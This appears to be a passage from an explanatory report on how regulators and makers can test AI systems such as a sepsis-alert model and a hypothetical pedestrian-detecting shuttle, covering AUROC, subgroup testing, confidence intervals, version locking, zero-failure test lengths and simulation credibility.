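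AUROC compares the scores of ill patients with those of healthy ones, however many there are of each, so a model cannot get a high AUROC by ignoring a rare illness, although it can get a high accuracy that way. For the same reason, AUROC does not show what proportion of alerts will be correct. It also does not reflect how much harm errors cause, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

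AUROC can also hide poor performance on some groups of cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and a model that partly relies on the drain is least useful to the patients who still need a diagnosis.

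Statisticians disagree about how useful AUROC is. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that it is misleading when events are rare. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed frequencies, and a measure such as net benefit, but they say that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, a 2026 critique, is more critical of AUROC. It argues that the rates on the curve are calculated among patients whose condition is already known, whereas a doctor has to infer the condition from the score. An assessing body does not need to settle this dispute, because a high AUROC is insufficient for approval on either view.

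### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients may develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUROC of only 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, lower than the 93% that a system would have scored by never raising an alert.

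Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

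Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

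| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from one hospital could perform quite differently at another.

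*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, the model's sensitivity was 62%, its specificity 87.6% and its positive predictive value 14.5%. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so the model's accuracy works out at about 87%, while a system that never raised an alert would have been 97% accurate.

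At a single alert threshold of 25, the model's performance varied with age. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, the highest of the three age groups, but the model detected only 35% of sepsis cases because most of these patients' scores stayed below the threshold. Among patients over 69, it detected 67% of cases but also raised false alarms for about a third of those without sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues also found that the AUROC depended on what they counted as one case. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hourly whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. For patients who developed sepsis, the first method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and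 ignored earlier false alarms. Ward staff cannot do that because they do not know when sepsis will begin.

The second method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they moved from encounters to individual predictions. An applicant should therefore define what counts as one case before testing and explain why that definition fits how people will use the system. For the shuttle, 20 consecutive images of the same pedestrian are one encounter, and counting them as 20 would give slow walkers more weight than people who dart into the road.

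### What aggregate figures are good for

Regulators still need aggregate figures. The total harm a system is likely to cause is the sum, across all conditions, of the number of encounters times the error rate times the harm per error. A town needs that sum to estimate how many people a shuttle service is likely to injure. The EU's overall risk target for fully automated vehicles is also an aggregate.

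Choosing between versions also often requires a weighted total. Suppose an update to the shuttle's detector halves the miss rate on rainy nights to 5% but doubles the daytime rate to 0.4%. In 10,000 encounters with the test's mix of conditions, misses would rise from 50 to 58. With the mix expected in service, they would fall from about 200 to about 137. The table of separate rates cannot show whether the update is an improvement, because one rate improves and another worsens. The weighted total can show this if the weights are right and a miss does about the same harm by day as by night.

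Another argument for a single figure is that it leaves less room for picking favourable results. If a maker can choose from 20 independent measures, and an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In its draft, the FDA therefore asks applicants to name their main measures in advance, explain how they will account for testing several at once, and keep the test data hidden from developers.

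That supports fixing the measures in advance more than it supports using only one. A maker can also manipulate an overall figure by choosing the test cases. If the shuttle's maker added another 10,000 daytime encounters at the existing daytime miss rate, the overall miss rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.35% without any improvement in the detector. Requiring a pass in every condition prevents this, but it also gives a sound system more chances to fail by bad luck, especially in conditions with few test cases.

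The system with the best overall result is sometimes also the most consistent across groups. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on pedestrians in different poses and with different body parts hidden. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also showed the smallest differences between these groups, but the researchers could only establish this by measuring each group separately.

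Even a correctly weighted overall figure does not show who bears the risk. A cleaner who walks home at midnight all winter encounters the shuttle mostly in its worst conditions, so fewer misses at noon do not make her safer.

In its file, the shuttle's maker can claim that the detector found 99.5% of the pedestrians in this test. By using the timetable and weather records to weight the test's miss rates, it can also claim an expected miss rate of about 2.0% in the planned service, as long as the test rates hold on the street. Neither figure supports the claim that the detector is good enough for rainy nights, which the maker has listed among the shuttle's operating conditions and on which the detector misses one pedestrian in ten.

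## Testing and reporting performance by operating condition

To show how a system performs in each operating condition, an applicant has to plan the test around those conditions. The maker of the hypothetical shuttle discovered its detector's weakness on rainy nights because the test happened to include 200 such encounters. With only 20, there would have been a 12% chance that the detector missed nobody and the weakness stayed hidden.

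The applicant first chooses the conditions and sets the number of cases for each. It then collects independent data, locks the version of the system, runs the test once and reports every result.

### Choosing the conditions

The test should cover every value that the ODD lists as included. It should also cover situations from the hazard analysis that an ODD table can leave out, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

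The original wording of the European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles divides traffic scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical situations within the ODD. Critical scenarios lead to emergency operation and include very unlikely events and conditions that expose the system's limits, such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles a camera. Failure scenarios involve a faulty component. For the shuttle, a person on a marked crossing on a rainy night is a nominal scenario, the child behind the van is a critical one, and a camera that stops working is a failure scenario.

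The manufacturer selects the scenarios, so an assessing body should check how the manufacturer separates nominal scenarios from critical ones. The regulation gives heavy rain as an example of a critical condition, but the shuttle's manufacturer has declared rain of up to 5 mm an hour part of normal service. If it moved its hardest wet-weather cases into the critical category, its results for nominal scenarios would improve without any change to the detector.

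For medical devices, the FDA's non-binding draft recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. The user's level of skill can also be a condition. In aviation, EASA (2026) suggested in a conference paper that authorities ask applicants early on whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but it did not present this as a requirement.

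The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. A medical study that distinguishes two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups, three hospitals and three scanners has 270 combinations, so 1,000 patients would average fewer than four per combination.

Software testers often deal with this through combinatorial coverage. Instead of testing every combination of all attributes, they make sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Three attributes with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

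| Test | Weather | Light | Camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Clean |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dirty |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Dirty |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Clean |

Testing pairs saves more tests as the number of attributes grows. Four attributes with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of values. Testing pairs can still miss combinations of three values. The table, for example, has no rainy night with a dirty lens, which may be the worst combination. Testers can cover every set of three values instead, which takes more tests, or add the combinations marked as dangerous in the hazard analysis.

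Combinatorial coverage also does not determine how many test cases each combination needs. In ordinary software, one run can reveal a fault that occurs every time, but a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians on rainy nights would pass a single test in those conditions nine times out of ten.

### How many cases each condition needs

On dry nights the detector missed 12 pedestrians in 800 encounters, or 1.5%, which is below the maker's 2% limit. But a detector with a true miss rate of 2.2% would also miss 12 or fewer in about one such test in ten. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, has these limits:

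[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of encounters, and z sets the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). For dry nights, p is 0.015 and n is 800:

(0.0174 ± 0.0088) / 1.0048 ≈ 0.009 to 0.026

The interval for dry nights therefore runs from about 0.9% to 2.6%. Because this range includes the 2% limit, the test does not establish whether the detector meets it. For rainy nights, with 20 misses in 200 encounters, the interval runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%, so its lower end is more than three times the limit.

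Textbooks often give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly when errors are rare. If the detector missed nobody, this interval would have zero width, as if a miss were impossible.

The FDA draft says that conclusions based on observed rates alone are generally not acceptable in the main analysis. An applicant can instead compare one end of the interval with its performance goal. For the shuttle, the upper end would have to be below 2%. A detector whose true miss rate was exactly 2% would then pass only about 2.5% of the time.

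The maker can use the same rule to plan the size of its test. If the observed rate stayed at 1.5%, the upper end of the interval would fall to 2% at about 3,000 encounters. A test of that size could still easily fail, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1.5% does worse than 1.5% in roughly half of all tests. To have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test, the maker would need about 5,700 encounters on dry nights. If the maker first improved the detector to a true miss rate of 1%, about 1,300 encounters would be enough, so improving the detector might cost less than collecting the extra data.

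The FDA draft recommends adequate statistical power in a subgroup only if the applicant makes a specific performance claim about it. For other subgroups, the applicant should try to include enough patients for the results to be meaningful. This compromise is practical because adequate power for every rare form of a disease could make a study impossibly large. But if a device detects 27 of 30 ill patients in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 74% to 97%, so the applicant could report 90% even if the device misses about a quarter of such patients.

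An applicant can also avoid the stricter demand by making no claim about a subgroup that its indications for use still cover. Reviewers should therefore treat a wide interval as a lack of evidence, not as a sign that the subgroups perform alike. The shuttle's maker cannot do this, because it has made a specific claim about each of its four conditions by setting a limit for each.

### Collecting independent test data

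*Article 10* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. "Validation" means tuning here, as it does in engineering. The data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, and the provider must identify any gaps that prevent compliance.

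These requirements do not apply yet, and they contain no numbers. Article 10 also allows several data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination. On a generous reading, a provider could therefore put all its data from rainy nights into the training set and none into the test set. The test would then provide no evidence of how the system performs on rainy nights, so an assessing body needs to examine the test data separately.

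In its 2024 concept paper, EASA names the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges of machine learning in aviation. Broadly, complete data cover the whole ODD, while representative data contain its conditions in realistic proportions. These aims can conflict. The shuttle's maker expects 15% of encounters in service to be on rainy nights, so a representative test of 10,000 encounters would include 1,500 such encounters. Four equal groups of 2,500 would give a more precise result for rainy nights but would not match the proportions expected in service. The maker can still use equal groups if it reports each one separately and weights their rates by expected share of encounters when calculating the overall rate.

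Test data must also be independent of the training data. If engineers shuffle all their images and set aside a tenth for testing, video frames a fraction of a second apart will end up in both sets. The model will then be tested on near-copies of its training images, a problem known as data leakage. Engineers can prevent this by putting all data from the same recording, evening or patient in the same set before training starts, and by keeping the test data where the developers cannot access them.

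In its draft, the FDA goes further and says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. A single test site is generally not enough, and at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". Data from abroad may not reflect American patients or medical practice, and the FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than traditional devices. Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, similarly said that developers should validate algorithms in the intended use population, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in April 2026.

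Testing at three sites is a modest safeguard. If a program worked badly in one hospital in five, there would be a 51% chance that three hospitals chosen at random would all be free of the problem. With ten hospitals, that chance would fall to 11%.

The shuttle needs a different kind of independent test because it will drive in only one district. Testing it on new evenings and with new pedestrians in that district is more relevant than testing it in another town, although the results would provide little evidence about whether the service could expand elsewhere.

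Test data collected separately from the training data can still share the same flaw. The FDA mentions photographs of skin cancer that include a ruler. A model might learn to recognise rulers instead of cancer, and it would look accurate when tested on images from other clinics that also include rulers in their photographs of cancer.

The reference labels, the "correct" answers against which the maker scores the system, can be wrong too. Workers who mark pedestrians may overlook someone in dark clothing on a rainy night. If the detector overlooks the same person, the maker does not count the encounter, and the measured miss rate is too low. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. The shuttle's maker could also check for overlooked pedestrians with a heat-sensing camera, or ask volunteers to cross at recorded places and times.

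Even separate encounters may not be fully independent of one another. Those from one evening share the same rain and the same state of the camera lens. Statisticians can allow for this by calculating an effective number of encounters:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of encounters per evening, and r measures how alike the results within an evening are. An r of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different evenings. If the 200 rainy-night encounters came from ten evenings with 20 each, and r was 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 69 independent encounters, and the interval would widen to between 4.9% and 19.3%.

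Counting video frames instead of encounters would make the result look far too precise. With 20 frames per encounter, the 200 encounters would count as 4,000 cases. If the detector missed 10% of the frames, the interval would narrow to 9.1%–11.0%, even though the maker had observed no additional people.

The FDA warns about the same mistake with repeated measurements of one patient. One remedy it names is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random sample from the test data and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. The computer has to draw all of a patient's results together, just as the shuttle's maker would draw all the results from one evening together.

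### Locking the version and running the test once

Before the test, the maker locks the model, the score threshold for reporting a pedestrian, the software that prepares the images and the camera settings, because changing any of these can change the miss rate. An assessing body can use a cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that the vehicle contains the same file the maker tested.

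The European Commission's vehicle regulation requires an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. The manufacturer defines this number, so it is only as reliable as the manufacturer's procedures for updating it. The vehicle's records of events such as collisions must also identify the software that was running. In its draft, the FDA asks applicants to describe any differences between the tested and released versions and to assess how they might affect safety and effectiveness.

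The maker also writes its analysis plan before anyone sees the results. The plan states the conditions, the limits, the sample sizes, what counts as an encounter or a miss, and how to treat unreadable images. The FDA recommends such a plan even for a study of archived data, because an applicant could otherwise choose records that favor its device.

After the detector fails on rainy nights, the shuttle's maker will want to retrain it and test it again. By then the maker's engineers will know which 20 pedestrians the detector missed and can adjust it until it finds them. Good results on the same images would therefore be weak evidence. The maker needs to film new rainy nights or use a second test set that it has kept from its engineers.

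Even with fresh data for each attempt, a detector with a 2.5% chance of passing a test has a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The file should therefore list every attempt, including the failures. The FDA asks applicants to justify repeated tests and any departures from the plan.

### Reporting every condition

The maker's criterion distinguishes dry days from rainy days, so the report has to split the 9,000 daytime encounters. The full table might look like this, with all figures invented and each encounter treated as independent:

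| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% | 0.09% to 0.26% | Met |
| Rainy day | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.3% | Met |
| Dry night | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.6% | Not shown |
| Rainy night | 200 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% | Exceeded |

The dry-night row would look like a pass without the intervals. They show that the maker needs more data for dry nights and either a better detector or a narrower ODD for rainy nights.

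The report also has to account for cases the system rejected. The FDA draft describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app rejects more images as low quality and appears more accurate, but many of the rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA suggests reporting the proportion of rejected cases and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error.

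The same could happen with the shuttle. Suppose it would have missed the pedestrian in 20 of the 200 rainy-night encounters, but its software rejected the images from 15 of those 20 as unreadable. The maker could then report 5 misses in 185 encounters, or 2.7%. The FDA's worst-case calculation would count the 15 rejected encounters as misses, which brings the rate back to 10%.

The AI Act requires more detail about performance in the technical documentation, which authorities and notified bodies can examine, than in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions to state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must give performance for specific persons or groups only "when appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which predates the 2026 amendments,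 the technical documentation must include the degrees of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

A hospital or city that buys a system may therefore get less information than an assessing body about the groups for which the system performs poorly. Neither provision expressly requires the number of cases or a confidence interval, and without these a reader cannot judge whether a result could be due to chance. The FDA draft recommends that a device's labelling give confidence intervals for all performance estimates. The EU's information document for automated vehicles has a separate entry for the uncertainty of the results.

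### Many comparisons and small groups

Requiring a pass in every condition does not make it easier for a poor system to gain approval, because a detector inadequate on rainy nights still has to pass the rainy-night test. But it can make a good detector much less likely to be approved. If a detector has an 80% chance of passing in each of four conditions, and the results are independent, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. To raise the chance of passing all four to 80%, the maker needs a chance of about 95% in each. If the true miss rate is 1.5%, that takes about 8,800 encounters per condition instead of 5,700.

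Searching for groups on which a system performs poorly can find weaknesses that do not exist. Suppose a medical program works equally well for everyone, and a reviewer checks 12 separate subgroups with a test that wrongly signals a difference 5% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong signal is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each one requires stronger evidence. This reduces wrong signals but makes real weaknesses harder to detect.

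How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the result will be used. If an applicant wants to advertise that its device works especially well for older patients, a strict correction is reasonable. If a subgroup looks unusually weak, a reviewer can ask for more data without requiring the same standard of proof, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while dismissing a real weakness could injure patients.

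Hierarchical models reduce the noise in small groups by combining each group's result with those of similar groups. Suppose 20 of the rainy-night encounters took place at one crossing, where the detector missed five pedestrians, or 25%. The rate for all rainy nights is 10%. Since 20 encounters are so few, some of the difference is probably luck. A simple hierarchical model would estimate the miss rate at this crossing as:

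w × 25% + (1 − w) × 10%

The weight w is the variance between crossings divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. If the true rates at different crossings have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the variance between crossings is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance due to chance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045. The weight is then 0.36, and the estimate is about 15%.

The result depends on which groups the modeller treats as similar. If the model combined rainy nights with dry days, the good daytime results would pull the rainy-night estimate down. The applicant should therefore report the raw counts next to the model's estimates. Hierarchical models are useful for deciding where to test next, but a weak basis for declaring that a small group has passed. In this example, almost two-thirds of the weight in the crossing's estimate comes from the average for all rainy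 nights.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

These methods work only on attributes that have been recorded. The easiest remedy is to record more of them during the test, such as the shuttle's speed, the state of the lens and the type of street lamp. In medicine, missing patient information may prevent an applicant from analysing results by demographic group. Under the FDA draft, the applicant should then explain why it cannot do the analysis and how it has controlled the resulting risks.

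Staff can also look for patterns in the errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 pedestrians whom the detector missed on rainy nights were carrying umbrellas. Many people carry umbrellas in the rain, so this count proves little on its own, and staff also have to review the 180 pedestrians whom the detector found. If 36 of them had umbrellas, the detector missed 12 of 48 people with umbrellas (25%) and 8 of 152 without (5%).

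Algorithms can run this search on a larger scale. Some look through combinations of recorded attributes for groups with high error rates. Others group images that the model represents similarly, and a person then tries to identify what the images in a weak group have in common. This last step can fail, as it partly did with the chest X-ray groups in the previous section. A developer can do much less about a group that nobody can describe than about one such as people with umbrellas, for which the shuttle's maker can collect more training images.

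An algorithm that tries thousands of groupings will also find some that look weak by chance. The maker should therefore confirm the umbrella problem on new rainy nights, without reusing the encounters that first suggested it, before relying on the 25% figure.

A search of the test data cannot find a group that is missing from it. If no wheelchair user crossed the shuttle's path during the test, neither the staff nor an algorithm would find any misses. The European Commission's vehicle regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a driving system may have to detect. By comparing that list with its test data, the maker could notice the gap and arrange tests with wheelchair users.

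## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

A test can also miss a failure because it is rare. The detector's weakness on rainy nights appeared within 200 encounters, but a fault that kills someone once in ten million hours of driving will almost certainly not appear in any test a shuttle maker can afford. The applicant then has to argue from the absence of failures, and the strength of that argument depends on how long the system ran without one.

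### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, the test must be so long that a system with failure probability p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

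For the shuttle's limit of 2%, n is 149. If the detector finds every pedestrian in 149 independent encounters in one condition, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% in that condition. The intervals in the previous section allowed only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Under that slightly stricter standard, the maker would need 183 encounters without a miss.

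This is the smallest test that can support the claim, and a decent detector will often fail it. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of finding all 149 people. The maker could decide beforehand to allow one miss, which raises the number of people needed to 236. Restarting the count after each miss would be the same as repeating the test until the detector passed.

The rule also works for failures per hour. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles gives an indicative fatality rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, in a footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II. A manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission's 2026 amendment on automated parking left the footnote unchanged.

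A fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A hundred shuttles running day and night would take 34 years to do this. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that the test hours resemble the planned service.

### Why longer tests do not solve the problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

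Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive faults had reduced one program's failure probability from 98% to less than 0.1% per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

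Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, in the hope that they will rarely fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests, because some inputs are hard for any program. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of people in easy encounters and 19% in hard ones, and half of all encounters are hard. Each misses 10% overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss the same person 1% of the time. But even if they fail independently within each group, both miss the same person 1.8% of the time.

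Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who knows only how long a system has run without failure. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Better statistical methods cannot remove this limit, because the observer has too little evidence.

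In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that the limit set by these arguments depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected the reading that their work sets one numerical ceiling for all software, which ranges from nuclear protection programs that may have only a few lines of code to air traffic control systems with many interacting layers.

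### Mileage and driverless fleets

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to autonomous cars. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

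That is a minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The benchmark includes all US roads and vehicles. Excluding motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times higher, would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage.

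The largest assumption in the number of years is the size of the fleet. Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times what Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would manage. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

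| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.04 | 0.23 | −94% |
| An airbag deployment | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.83 | 3.91 | −82% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, about 3, 66 and 156. Even the upper ends of the intervals are far below the human rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

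A better objection would be that the comparison is biased. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also raises the human rate of crashes causing any injury, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. The serious-injury count is only about three crashes, and it leaves out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. A few missing cases would change the rate considerably but would not bring it close to the human benchmark.

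The record is therefore good evidence that these cars injure fewer people on these streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died, 220.6 million miles would support only an upper limit of about 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reaching 8.8 billion miles would take another 41 years.

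The results also apply only to similar driving. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of the cities in the data gets significant snow. The shuttle's maker cannot use this record as evidence for a different vehicle in a different town. The maker also cannot collect a similar record before its first approval, because Waymo's miles come from cities where Waymo already runs a taxi service.

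### Near misses and track tests

A test gives results sooner if it counts more frequent events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's study, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles of driving could then show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal.

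Minor crashes can stand in for serious ones only if the ratio between them is similar for people and machines, and in Waymo's data it is not. Human drivers have about 17 injury crashes for every one with a serious injury. Applying that ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would predict about nine serious ones, three times the actual number. The proxy therefore overstates Waymo's risk, but it would understate the risk of a system that avoided minor bumps and occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

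Near misses, such as emergency braking that only just prevents a collision, are even more frequent and have the same weakness. Engineers could also reduce the number of near misses by making the vehicle brake less readily. An applicant can use near misses to find hazards early, but it needs separate evidence before using them to estimate how many deaths to expect.

Track tests let engineers create a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. The European Commission's regulation requires the approval authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and one standing in the lane, where those situations are part of the ODD. Such tests can show that the brakes, sensors and software work together on a real vehicle, but they cannot establish a low failure rate, since 20 successful runs support only the claim that the failure probability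 is below 14%.

### What makes a simulation credible

Simulation can fill in the cases between those few runs. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once in every 1,000 hours of shuttle service. If the shuttle kills the child in at most one such encounter in 10,000, this hazard causes at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A run of 30,000 independent simulated encounters without a death would support the 1-in-10,000 limit under the zero-failure rule, and a computer might complete them in days. The shuttle would need 30 million hours on the road to have that many encounters.

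Butler and Finelli recognised that engineers can test software quickly if it rarely has to act. But the test time saved in this example depends on the figure of one child stepping out per 1,000 hours, which the maker must measure on real streets. If children step out ten times as often, the death rate that the tests can support is ten times higher. The simulation also covers only the hazards that someone thought to include.

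The European Commission's regulation allows simulation as evidence for approval, but not as the only evidence. The manufacturer must submit a "simulation handbook" that explains what the simulation is for, why its results are credible, which parts of the ODD it covers, what it leaves out and how its assumptions limit its use. A June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add a similar duty to the draft UN rules by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

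The manufacturer must then compare the simulation with reality. It chooses measures such as the detection rate, the time to collision or the moment braking starts, and sets in advance how closely the two must agree. The authority may run its own physical tests to check the complete simulation.

A simulator can produce about as many failures as a real test and still be unreliable. Suppose the shuttle's maker recreates its 200 rainy-night encounters in a simulator, and the detector misses 18 people, compared with 20 in the real test. If only eight of those 18 were also missed on the street, the simulated rain is probably causing different errors from real rain. The maker would then have little reason to trust the simulator's results for heavier rain or another crossing.

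Because some errors come from the simulation program itself, the regulation requires checks for coding and rounding errors. It also requires a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result most. If a small change in the assumed reflectivity of wet clothing doubles the miss rate, the maker needs good measurements of that reflectivity. The maker must also keep every version of the simulation that produced evidence for approval, so that an assessing body can trace a result to the version that produced it.

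Finally, the manufacturer has to estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how it affects the results. Where the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must leave a safety margin. Uncertainty about structure is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can directly measure the effect of something missing from the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that kills someone once in 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁷ to the expected number of deaths per hour, which equals the whole indicative target, and running the same simulator for longer would not reduce it.

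Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that checks whether each answer is correct, had become more important.

### Combining driving with earlier evidence

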